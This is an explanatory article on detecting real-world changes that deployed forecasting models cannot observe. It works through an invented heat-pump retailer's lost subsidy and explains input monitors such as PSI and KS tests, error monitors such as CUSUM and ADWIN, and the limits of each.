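# Real-World Changes That Deployed Forecasting Models Cannot Observe, and How They Are Detected

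## What a deployed forecasting model sees and what it does not

A forecasting model is a formula or program that uses available data to estimate a quantity that nobody can measure yet, such as next month's electricity demand or the number of borrowers who will miss a payment this year. Analysts fit the model to past data, and it reproduces the regularities that held in that period. A deployed model is in routine use, which means that it issues forecasts on a schedule and that people or other software act on them, for example by ordering stock or assigning nurses to shifts. After deployment, the model usually stays the same until someone refits it.

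A model can forecast well in a changing world if the way the world changes stays the same. Forecasters normally assume that it will, according to R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, so they expect a volatile market to stay volatile. Forecasts go wrong when that assumption fails. The textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* gives the example of hospital admissions, which follow regular patterns by hour and season, so a hospital with long records can forecast them well. COVID-19 changed those patterns and made the records less useful for predicting future admissions.

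The pandemic was obvious to anyone running a hospital. Other changes, such as a subsidy lapsing or a competitor opening across the road, are less obvious. Everyone in the trade may know about them even though the model's data contain no sign of them. An invented retailer that sells heat pumps (electric heaters that draw warmth from the outside air or the ground) will serve as an example.

### Inputs, forecasts and late outcomes

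The retailer's model forecasts weekly heat-pump sales four weeks ahead from past sales, the price, the temperature and the calendar. These are its *inputs*, the data it uses to issue a forecast; statisticians call them predictors and machine-learning researchers call them features. *Forecasting with regression* points out that calendar variables are known in advance, but the future values of most inputs are not. The retailer can plan its own price four weeks out, but for the temperature it has to use a weather forecast or a seasonal average.

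A model can respond only to the inputs it is given. The simplest time-series methods use only the history of the series. They extrapolate its trend and seasonal pattern and, according to *Forecasting data and methods*, "ignore all other information", including marketing, competitors and the state of the economy. Adding price and temperature, as the retailer has done, lets the model respond to those two variables but to nothing else outside the series.

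The *outcome* is the actual value of the quantity being forecast, once it is known (called the label or ground truth in machine-learning papers). The *horizon* is the time between issuing a forecast and the period it is about. The retailer issues each forecast at the end of a week for the fourth week after, and counts the horizon to the end of that week, so the horizon is four weeks. The sales figures take another week to compile. The *outcome delay* is the time from issuing a forecast to learning the outcome. It equals the horizon plus any reporting lag, here five weeks.

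The delay before a forecast can be scored has two parts. The first is the forecast horizon. In an example from Zhao and Shen (2024), *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, a model at time 5 uses the values observed at times 1 to 5 to forecast those at times 6, 7 and 8, so nobody can score the whole forecast before time 8. The second is the time between when an observation occurs and when it becomes usable. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, list metering, verification and data processing as reasons for it.

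Zhao and Shen measured how much the wait for outcomes affects forecasting models that keep updating themselves. They tested three models on five public datasets, with each model learning at every step from one recent example. In the realistic version, this was the newest example whose outcomes had all arrived. In the other version, which would be impossible in deployment, it was the example from one step earlier, most of whose outcomes were still in the future. The realistic version's mean squared error was 107% higher on average, and the gap tended to grow with the forecast horizon.

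Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to changes in the data during the wait, but part of it probably comes from a leak. The outcomes in the impossible version overlap almost completely with the values that the model has to forecast next, so that version trained on many of the answers. Fentazi and colleagues found that this kind of leak inflated the apparent gains of simple updating methods by up to 110%. But they also tested delays longer than the minimum without any leak, and on one benchmark with a lot of drift, every updating method that differed measurably from the unchanged model did worse than it. Old outcomes can be a poor guide to current conditions even when they are accurate.

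In normal times the retailer sells an average of 1,000 heat pumps a week, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 80. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, sales fall within 80 units of the forecast in about two weeks out of three.

A *monitor* is a rule for deciding, from the data observed so far, whether to raise an alarm. It normally receives inputs and forecasts immediately and outcomes later. Sometimes it receives only some of the outcomes, as when a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

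### Context

Everything else is context. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, defines context as any auxiliary information beyond a model's features (inputs), predictions (forecasts) and labels (outcomes). The text of a law and an engineer's note that the price column now excludes tax are both context. What counts as context depends on the model. Temperature is an input for this retailer's model but would be context for a competitor's model that uses only past sales.

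Leest and colleagues found that most monitoring research focuses on the model's own data and largely neglects context. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical online shop whose model predicts which customers are about to stop buying. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop, and a monitor raises an alarm. The cause may be a marketing campaign that has temporarily brought in older shoppers, in which case the engineer should wait. It may be a competitor's flash sale that has changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or the visits may still be happening, but someone has changed the format of a data table without telling anyone, and the engineer should repair the data pipeline. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs the campaign calendar, market news and the pipeline's error logs to tell them apart. Leest and colleagues propose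 a framework for organising such information.

An older name for this idea, *hidden context*, comes from Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996). They noted that "mild weather" means something different in Siberia and in Central Africa. Their practical example was a system that learned to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on the current mix of disk, processor and memory demands, but the system could observe only queue lengths. The same queue length could therefore indicate overload under one workload but not under another.

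Widmer and Kubat designed learning algorithms to detect a change of context without being told about it. The algorithms did this largely by tracking their own accuracy and treating a sharp drop as a sign of change. This worked in a setting where the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction, but the retailer has to wait five weeks for its answers.

### Input shift, concept drift and context shift

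Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(y|x) describes how the outcome is distributed when the inputs are x. An *input shift* between times t and u is a change in the first:

P_t(x) ≠ P_u(x)

An unusually cold autumn is an input shift (also called covariate shift or virtual drift) for the retailer. Low temperatures are more common than usual, but buyers respond to cold as they always have. The forecasts may still be less accurate, because a model fitted to few freezing weeks can predict them poorly.

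*Concept drift* is a change in the second:

P_t(y|x) ≠ P_u(y|x)

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new tax law, which changes the attributes associated with being a compliant taxpayer. Even if the taxpayers and their incomes stay the same, the law changes which of them count as compliant.

Input shift and concept drift can each occur without the other, because the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is a product, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), and either factor can change while the other stays the same. Webb and colleagues give a numerical example of concept drift without input shift. A factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then improves product a, halving its defect rate to 5%. P(y|x) has changed, but P(x) has not, because the factory still makes the two products in equal numbers.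 Now suppose the factory keeps these defect rates but raises the share of product a from 50% to 80%. This is input shift without concept drift. The overall defect rate falls from 7.5% to 6%, so a change in average outcomes does not by itself prove concept drift.

Webb and colleagues, like many later papers, call any change in the joint distribution concept drift, and distinguish "real" drift, in P(y|x), from "virtual" drift, in P(x). The narrower sense of concept drift, which covers only changes in P(y|x), suits forecasting better because these changes make a fitted formula wrong for inputs it used to handle well. They are also harder to detect, typically requiring outcomes, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). When P(x) stays the same, a monitor that has only inputs and forecasts cannot detect a change in P(y|x) even in principle,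 though people who know the context may.

A *context shift* is a change in the context that alters how the outcome depends on the inputs, or what the data mean. The end of a subsidy is an example of the first kind. As an example of the second, suppose a software update removes sales tax from the retailer's price column. Buyers pay the same prices and buy as many heat pumps as before, but a recorded price of 5,000 now means that the buyer paid more than 5,000. Many changes in the world are not context shifts. For example, moving the retailer's head office does not make the forecasts less accurate.

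The link between context shift and concept drift is a line of algebra. Let z be a fact outside the model's inputs, such as whether a subsidy is in force. Then

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) × P(z|x)

The left-hand side is the relationship that the model estimates. On the right, P(y|x, z) describes how people buy at given inputs with or without the subsidy, and P(z|x) is the chance that the subsidy is in force at those inputs. When the subsidy ends, z changes, but P(y|x, z) can stay the same because buyers' tastes need not have changed. For a model without z among its inputs, this is concept drift. If z were an input and the training data had covered periods with and without the subsidy, the same event would be an input shift.

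This may be why authors classify similar events differently. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a change in credit-card fraudsters' tactics as an example of virtual drift, whereas Webb and colleagues treat a new form of fraud as drift in P(y|x). Both can be right. The drift is virtual if the new tactic produces unusual transactions of a kind that was always suspicious, but P(y|x) has changed if the fraud now looks like ordinary shopping.

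*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change in what produces the outcome leaves P(x) unchanged as long as the outcome does not influence any of the inputs. If it does, the change can spread to them. The retailer's model uses past sales as an input, so a fall in sales will appear in the inputs too, but only after the sales figures have come in.

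### The subsidy ends

In every week of the retailer's training data, the state paid part of the cost of each heat pump. Then a law ended the subsidy. Number the weeks so that week 1 is the first without it; parliament had passed the law, with the end date in it, twelve weeks earlier. Sales fall from 1,000 a week to 700. The price column holds the retailer's list price, which stays where it was. Temperature and calendar look normal as well. (In practice customers might hurry to buy before the deadline. The example leaves this out.)

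| Time | What happens | Latest weekly sales the model has |
|---|---|---|
| End of week −12 | Parliament passes the law | Week −13 |
| End of week −3 | Retailer issues its forecast for week 1: 1,000 | Week −4 |
| End of week 0 | Subsidy ends; forecast for week 4: 1,000 | Week −1 |
| End of week 1 | First week of 700 closes; forecast for week 5: 1,000 | Week 0 |
| End of week 2 | Figures for week 1 arrive; retailer issues its forecast for week 6 | Week 1 |

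The law had passed nine weeks before the retailer issued its forecast for week 1. The first sales figure from a week without the subsidy arrived at the end of week 2, and by then the retailer had already issued its forecasts for weeks 1 to 5. Each was about 300 units too high, or 3.75 times the standard deviation of the usual errors. If the retailer ordered to match these forecasts, it bought about 1,500 more heat pumps than it could sell in those weeks.

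The law was public, so anyone who followed energy policy could have known the date twelve weeks ahead. Manufacturers and installers had strong reason to follow it because their orders depended on it. The retailer's buyers may well have heard about the deadline from them, and its sales staff from customers who asked about it. Even shop-floor staff who had missed the news might have noticed in week 1 that fewer people were asking about heat pumps, a week or more before the official figure. The analysts who ran the model would have known if any of these people had told them, or if they had read about the law themselves.

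The law fixed the date, but the figure of 700 depended on how many buyers would stay away. The retailer had to estimate that using judgement or evidence from places where a similar subsidy had already ended, because its own data contained no week without the subsidy.

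## Monitoring the inputs

An input monitor compares the data reaching a model now with data from a period when the model worked well. It needs no outcomes, so it can raise an alarm soon after the data change. Banks have long relied on such monitors because they wait so long for outcomes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%. The lender has to wait twelve months to learn whether about five of them default, but it can compare them with earlier customers on the day they apply.

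### Range and schema checks

The simplest monitors test the data against fixed rules. A schema specifies which columns a table should have and the type of data in each. A schema check raises an alarm if the price column disappears or holds text instead of numbers. A range check raises one if a value, such as a temperature of 400 degrees, falls outside set limits. Other rules limit the share of missing values and the age of the newest record.

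Engineers often base these rules on their own judgement. One rule in the review by Leest and colleagues triggers an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. The reasons for such limits may be recorded only in chat messages or personal notes, which makes the limits hard for other teams to reuse.

Fixed rules catch obvious faults with little effort but miss wrong values that look plausible. For example, when the software update removes sales tax from the retailer's price column, the new prices are still reasonable and pass a range check. To notice the drop, the retailer has to compare the whole column before and after the update.

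### Comparing one input at a time

The most widely used comparison in lending is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input's values into bins and works out the share of the old data and the share of the new data in each bin. If q_j is the old share in bin j and p_j is the new share, then

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

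Suppose a lender divided its past applicants by income into four bins of 25% each. This year's shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

| Income bin | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |

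The contributions add up to about 0.23. The shares in the lowest and highest bins both changed by 15 percentage points, but the lowest bin contributes almost twice as much because a 60% fall is a larger change on a logarithmic scale than a 60% rise.

Practitioners usually compare the result with two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.25. Du Pisanie and colleagues credit these to Lewis, who wrote about credit scoring in the 1990s. In their account, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value between the thresholds means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial one. Yurdakul and Naranjo's *Statistical properties of the population stability index* calls the middle band a moderate change and the top band a change that requires action. The lender's 0.23 is therefore a small or moderate change, 0.02 below the threshold for action.

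Yurdakul and Naranjo criticize banks for using the thresholds without considering error rates. A monitor's *false alarm rate* is how often it alarms when nothing relevant has changed, and its *power* is how often it alarms when something has. Both depend on the number of records and bins. If nothing has changed and the old shares are exact, the PSI multiplied by the number of new records roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With 100 new records and four equal bins, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 about 2% of the time. With ten bins, this happens more than a third of the time. With 10,000 records and four bins, it almost never happens, and chance pushes the PSI above even 0.001, a hundredth of the threshold, less than 5% of the time.

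The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For any value x, let F_old(x) be the share of old records at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share for new records. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

At the upper edges of the lender's four bins, the old cumulative shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the new ones are 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. The largest gap at those edges is 20 percentage points. The analyst calculates the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm if it is below a limit, usually 5%. At that limit, a gap of about 19 points is enough to raise an alarm with 100 records from each period, and 2 points are enough with 10,000 from each. The test requires values with a natural order, so it works for income but not for the channel through which someone applied for a loan, while the PSI works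 for both.

### Comparing several inputs together

Suppose the retailer used to discount heat pumps in cold weeks and now gives the same discounts in mild weeks. The combination of prices and temperatures has changed, but each has the same distribution as before, so testing either one alone doesn't detect the change.

Kernel methods can detect this kind of change. A kernel is a formula that scores the similarity of two records, for example from 1 if they are identical to nearly 0 if they are far apart. The analyst averages the similarity over pairs of old records, pairs of new records, and pairs with one of each. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

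MMD² = average(old, old) + average(new, new) − 2 × average(old, new)

The statistic used to compare two sets of input records is close to zero when both come from the same distribution. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the analyst repeatedly shuffles records between the two sets, recalculates the statistic each time, and compares the original value with the results.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using part of the data for training and the rest for testing. With equal numbers of old and new records, the classifier should be right about half the time if nothing has changed. If it is right 70% of the time on a large test set, the inputs have changed, and the analyst can examine which ones the classifier relied on. The analyst has to leave out the date, because it separates old records from new ones even when nothing else differs.

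### Why there are so many alarms

A model with 100 inputs needs 100 single-input tests a day. With a 5% limit, these produce an average of five false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the inputs are independent, fewer than 1% of days pass without one. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, here to 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day at or below 5%. But it also reduces the power of each test. If an input's average moves by three times its standard error, a test detects the change about 85% of the time with the 5% limit, but only 32% of the time with the corrected limit.

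Large samples cause a different problem, because they make trivial changes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender whose 100,000 original customers were 50% men, compared with 50.5% in a later sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which triggers an alarm at any usual significance level, although few practitioners would care about the change. The PSI is only 0.0001. The problem is routine because a large bank may score millions of existing customers every month.

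Du Pisanie and colleagues propose measures that do not become more sensitive as the sample grows. One is the overlap between the old and new distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the income example this is 10 + 20 + 25 + 25, or 80%. Another is an effect size, calculated by dividing the change in each bin by √(q_j(1 − q_j)) and averaging the results with the old shares as weights. They suggest treating effect sizes above 0.1 as practically significant. The income example has an effect size of 0.23, more than twice that limit, although its PSI, also 0.23, is below the threshold for a substantial change. The 0.1 limit is also a rule of thumb, based on simulated examples.

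Standard significance tests also assume that records are independent and that they come from a single distribution unless something has changed. Weather and web traffic violate both assumptions. A monitor that compares January temperatures with a whole year's will raise an alarm every winter. Comparing them with earlier Januaries avoids this, but leaves only a few years of data.

Neighbouring values in a time series also tend to be similar, a property called autocorrelation. Suppose the correlation between temperatures one day apart is 0.8, and each extra day between them multiplies it by 0.8 again. Then 90 days provide about as much information about the average as 10 independent days. A test that treats them as 90 independent values underestimates the standard error by a factor of three, and its nominal 5% false alarm rate rises to about 50%.

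Monitoring inputs can produce so many alarms that engineers start to ignore them, a problem practitioners call *alert fatigue*. According to the review by Leest and colleagues, thresholds set without domain knowledge are poorly calibrated, and two-sample tests raise too many alerts.

### How well detectors perform

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, tested seven detectors that use only inputs on eleven real data streams. Only one stream, of insect recordings, had change points that allowed direct scoring. It contained five abrupt changes. The main score was the *mean time ratio*: the average interval between false alarms, divided by the average delay in detecting a change, times the share of changes detected. The three highest scores were:

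| Detector | Method | Records between false alarms | Delay in records | Changes missed | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Classifier that tells old from new | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | Test over ever finer subdivisions of the data | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | Model of the data as overlapping bell curves | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |

The other four scored between 4.7 and 10.6. D3 missed three of the five changes but still came first by a wide margin because its false alarms were so rare. A retailer that loses money on every missed change might well prefer BNDM, which missed none.

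The ratio is also undefined when there are fewer than two false alarms, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*. For detectors that track a classifier's errors, it can change greatly with the choice of classifier. In their tests, one detector's ratio fell from 29.6 to 1.1 when they switched classifiers. The detector then missed fewer changes and found them sooner, but it raised far more false alarms.

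The scores in the table are also each detector's best from many settings, and users cannot choose settings this way unless they know when changes occurred. Bad settings were common for some detectors. Across all streams, 45% of UDetect's runs produced no alarms, and 38% of OCDD's runs produced alarms at regular intervals regardless of the data. Lukats and colleagues excluded these runs from their analysis.

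How well input monitoring works also depends on the type of change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compares 14 detectors on seven real datasets to which the researchers added changes at known times. One detector, ABCD(X), uses only the inputs. It ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns. When they changed the labels of one class but not the inputs, ABCD(X) had nothing to detect, and its average rank was 13.1.

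ABCD(X) also did badly on one input shift, with an average rank of 12.7 when the researchers removed all records above the median of a single input. All these ranks come from favourable conditions. The researchers had shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, which also removed the seasonality and autocorrelation that cause many of the false alarms in practice.

### What an alarm leaves open

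Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause. If the online shop's campaign, its competitor's sale and its broken data feed all produce the same recorded drop in page visits, any distribution test gives the same result for all three. Each cause calls for a different response, and the wrong one can make matters worse. If an engineer retrains the model while the feed is broken, the model is fitted to false data and will be wrong once someone repairs the feed. Checks on the feed's format and age may reveal the fault, but an engineer cannot distinguish the campaign from the sale from page visits alone.

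Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending. A lender's model rates customers as high risk if they have had more than two credit enquiries in the past two months. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry per person. The model now rates some customers as riskier, although their risk has not changed. A monitor would detect the increase in enquiries, but someone has to know about the new lender to realise that the extra enquiry doesn't indicate higher risk.

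Inputs can also stay stable while real-world conditions change. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the inputs to a model for collecting overdue debts may stay stable for some time while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for customers to pay.

### Separating population changes from pipeline faults

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, address part of this ambiguity by distinguishing changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros,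 which doesn't make those users any more likely to leave.

The method estimates the model's current performance from older records whose outcomes are known. The analyst reproduces today's faults in those records. For example, if age is missing from 60% of today's records, the analyst deletes it from 60% of the old ones and fills the gaps as the live system does. The analyst then gives more weight to old records that resemble today's population, judging resemblance only by data that the faults have not affected. Finally, the analyst runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, the analyst repeats the test without that fault and leaves everything else the same.

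Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and on three datasets of subscriptions, trips and loans collected over time. The populations already differed between the old and new data, and the researchers added six types of simulated fault, including missing fields, outdated data and changed category codes. When data were missing from the subscription dataset, assuming that the model's accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Reproducing only the faults reduced the error to 12.3 points, reweighting alone reduced it to 4.5, and doing both reduced it to 3.0.

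The combination was usually the most accurate, but when data were missing from the loan dataset, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false positives. For every dataset, group of faults and performance measure, reweighting improved the average estimate of how much repairs helped.

Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for the subscription model, with five overlapping faults and outcomes that took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the pipeline failed to attach user profiles to many records, but repairing this would have helped little. Correcting the payment codes would have helped most. The size of an input shift is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms performance. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method did not detect it. The share of subscribers who left had almost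 doubled in a week, and the researchers did not establish why. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, so they did not cause it.

In most of the experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present. In practice, engineers would have to find the faults first. The estimates became less accurate when some faults remained unidentified. Reweighting also works only if people with the same recorded characteristics still behave as they did before.

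The method could therefore help identify a broken feed as the cause of the page-visits alarm if the pipeline's logs recorded the fault. It could not tell the campaign from the competitor's sale, since both change the population. Reweighting might work well for the campaign, which changes the mix of visitors, but it would fail for the sale if younger users with the same number of visits were now more likely to leave.

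### The heat-pump retailer's monitors

The retailer could run all these monitors on its own model after the subsidy ends. In week 1, the schema and range checks would raise no alarm because the price is a positive number, the temperature is plausible, the date is correct, and all three arrive on time.

Suppose the retailer waits 13 weeks and compares the inputs from those weeks with those from the same weeks of earlier years. The list price has not changed and the weather is normal for the season, so neither the PSI nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has a shift to detect. A classifier cannot distinguish the new weeks from the old ones by price, temperature and week of the year. If an alarm goes off, it is probably false. For example, 13 independent values spread over four equally likely bins leave at least one bin empty about 9% of the time, which makes the PSI infinite. Collecting more weeks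 would make empty bins less likely but would not reveal the end of the subsidy, because none of these columns records it.

The model's remaining input, past sales, does change. The first figure of 700 arrives at the end of week 2, and a range check might well flag it. But this figure is also the actual result used to measure the error of the forecast for week 1, so the range check can raise an alarm no sooner than a check on that error.

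## Monitoring forecast errors

The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast. The retailer's error for week 1 is 700 − 1,000, or −300 heat pumps. An error monitor raises an alarm when errors are too large, or too often in the same direction, to be plausibly due to chance. It can respond to concept drift even if the inputs look the same, and harmless input shifts, such as a cold spell that the model handles well, do not set it off. However, it has to wait for outcomes before it can detect a problem.

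### Tracking signals and CUSUM charts

One of the oldest error monitors is the *tracking signal*, the sum of all errors so far divided by their usual absolute size. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the signal goes above 4 or below −4. The retailer's absolute errors average about 64 units in normal times, so a single error of −300 gives a signal of −4.7 and raises an alarm. But chance errors also accumulate, because old errors are never removed from the sum. After ten normal weeks, the retailer's signal would be outside these limits about 31% of the time.

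The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by subtracting a small allowance each time and never letting the sum fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To detect falls in sales, the analyst calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (forecast_t − outcome_t) / σ − k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in normal times and k is the allowance. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h. A second sum, with the forecast and outcome swapped, detects rises.

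Typical values are k = 0.5 for the allowance and h = 5 for the alarm threshold, both in standard deviations. While the forecasts are right on average, the allowance keeps bringing each sum back to zero, so old errors stop affecting it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the two sums together raise a false alarm about once every 465 weeks, or nine years.

In the first week after the subsidy ends, the error of 3.75 standard deviations raises the sum to 3.75 − 0.5 = 3.25. In week 2 the sum reaches 6.5, which is above the threshold of 5. Sales figures take a week to compile, so the alarm comes at the end of week 3. If sales had fallen by only 80 units, or one standard deviation, the sum would have grown by an average of 0.5 a week and taken about ten weeks to reach the threshold.

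A simpler rule flags any single error beyond three standard deviations, here 240 units. It would catch the end of the subsidy from the figure for week 1, a week before the CUSUM, and it raises a false alarm only about once every 370 weeks. But it would take an average of 44 weeks to catch a fall of 80 units. An analyst can run both monitors to catch both large and small changes.

### What the delay costs

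The retailer keeps issuing forecasts while it waits for outcomes. If the outcome delay is D weeks (five for the retailer) and a monitor needs n outcomes to raise an alarm, the forecasts for n + D − 1 weeks are wrong before the first corrected one. The table assumes that the retailer fully corrects its forecasts as soon as it has the alarm.

| Fall in weekly sales | Method | Time of correction | Weeks over-forecast | Total excess |
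|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Adapts to the first figure | End of week 2 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 300 | CUSUM | End of week 3 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 80 | CUSUM | About end of week 11 | 14 | 1,120 |

No method that relies on sales figures can improve on the first row, because the retailer issued those five forecasts before the first figure arrived. At the end of week 2, the retailer could revise its forecasts for weeks 3 to 5, but this helps only if it can still cancel the orders.

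A model that adapts this fast also does worse in normal times. If it uses the latest figure as its forecast, its errors include the random variation in that figure as well as in the week it is forecasting. If the variation is independent from week to week, the standard deviation of its errors rises from 80 to 113.

The small fall is about a quarter of the size of the large one, but it adds more than 60% as much total forecast error before the same CUSUM detects it, because detection takes much longer.

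### Errors that are not independent

These false alarm rates assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true of forecasts made several weeks ahead. The retailer's forecast for any week uses sales figures that end five weeks earlier. If something unexpected changes sales in the meantime, it affects every forecast already issued, so several forecasts in a row are all too high or all too low.

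Suppose the level of sales moves by a small random amount each week, and the model updates its estimate of that level as new figures arrive. Each error is then the sum of five weekly surprises. Consecutive errors share four of these surprises, so their correlation is 0.8. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM that raised a false alarm once in nine years now raises one more than once a year, even though the model has not become less accurate.

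*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) examined the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. From 2014 to 2018, the correlation between one quarter's error and the next was 0.40 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.90 for forecasts made a year ahead.

Analysts can raise the alarm threshold, which also delays real alarms, or use a test that allows for correlation between forecast errors. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) take the second approach at the Bank in *Learning from forecast errors*. To test whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, they calculate a standard error that allows errors to be correlated over a period as long as the forecast horizon.

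### Adaptive windows and tests for structural breaks

A CUSUM requires the analyst to specify the normal level of the errors. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, estimates it from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà published the method in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the limit in its simplest form is

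ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

where n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the false alarm rate.

Suppose the retailer records 1 for each week when sales fall outside the range that should contain 95% of outcomes, and 0 for every other week. The average is about 0.05 over 100 normal weeks and about 0.96 after the subsidy ends. With δ at 5%, ADWIN raises an alarm after six of the new weeks, compared with two for the CUSUM. But ADWIN doesn't require the analyst to know the normal average, and its shortened window is useful for refitting the model because it contains mostly data from after the change.

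Economists more often use tests for *structural breaks*, which are lasting changes in the relationships that a model describes. In the classic test, the analyst picks a date, fits the model separately to the data before and after it, and checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. Monitoring is harder because nobody knows when a break will occur and new data keep arriving. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week on separate data, would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Sequential tests therefore set stricter limits to hold the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period to 5%.

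Abiry and colleagues apply a similar correction to rolling windows of 16 quarters, a procedure called a *fluctuation test*. They found that the Bank had significantly over-forecast wage growth one and two years ahead before the pandemic and significantly under-forecast it afterwards. A single test over the whole period could have missed this, because the two errors partly cancel. Abiry and colleagues acknowledge that short windows have less statistical power. Even a 16-quarter window covers four years, so for much of the four years after a change, it mixes old errors with new ones.

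### Checking prediction intervals

Many models issue a range as well as a single forecast. A 95% *prediction interval* should contain the outcome 95% of the time. For the retailer's usual forecast of 1,000, the interval is about 843 to 1,157. The outcomes for the first two weeks without the subsidy both fall outside it. If the errors were independent, this would happen by chance in about one in 400 pairs of weeks.

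Interval checks are especially useful when outcomes become less predictable but their average stays the same. If the standard deviation of the retailer's errors tripled to 240 while the average error stayed at zero, the intervals would contain only about 49% of outcomes. The retailer would then need to hold more spare stock.

It also helps to record whether outcomes outside the interval fall above or below it. An even split suggests that the model underestimates uncertainty, whereas misses on one side suggest that the average has moved.

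### Why some parameter changes are hard to see

Some changes barely affect forecast errors even when every outcome is available. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry found that economic forecasts fail mainly because the average of the quantity being forecast shifts. Changes in a model's other parameters are much harder to detect from its errors.

A simplified version of the retailer's model shows why:

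sales = a + b × (usual price − price) / 100

Suppose a is 1,000 and b is 20, so each 100 off the usual price adds 20 sales. If a falls to 700, every forecast is 300 units too high, and the CUSUM raises an alarm after two outcomes.

Suppose instead that buyers become less sensitive to price and b falls to 10. The forecasts are then too high in weeks with discounts and too low in weeks with high prices, but the average error is zero as long as the average price stays the same. If prices vary around that average with a standard deviation of 300, the change raises the standard deviation of the errors from 80 to about 85. The retailer would need about 700 weeks of errors to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase with a 5% false alarm rate.

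An analyst who suspected that buyers had become less sensitive to price could compare the forecast errors directly with the prices, and would need only about 45 weeks to detect the change. Otherwise, the change might go unnoticed until the retailer cut the price by 1,000 and got 100 extra sales instead of the 200 it expected.

### Failing segments and missing stock

Averages across customers or regions can hide failures too. Suppose the retailer sells equal numbers of heat pumps in ten regions, and forecast errors are independent across regions. A local competitor then halves the retailer's sales in one region, from 100 a week to 50. The drop is two standard deviations of that region's errors, but only 0.6 standard deviations of the total's. A CUSUM for the region would detect it in about four weeks, while a CUSUM for the total would take about 24.

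If sales fell by 50 in one region and rose by 50 in another at the same time, the total would not change. Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026) note in *DriftGuard* that changes at one level of a retail business can cancel out at higher levels.

Monitoring each region separately solves this, but it causes more false alarms, as testing many inputs does. Ten pairs of CUSUMs raise a false alarm about every 46 weeks, compared with every nine years when monitoring only the total.

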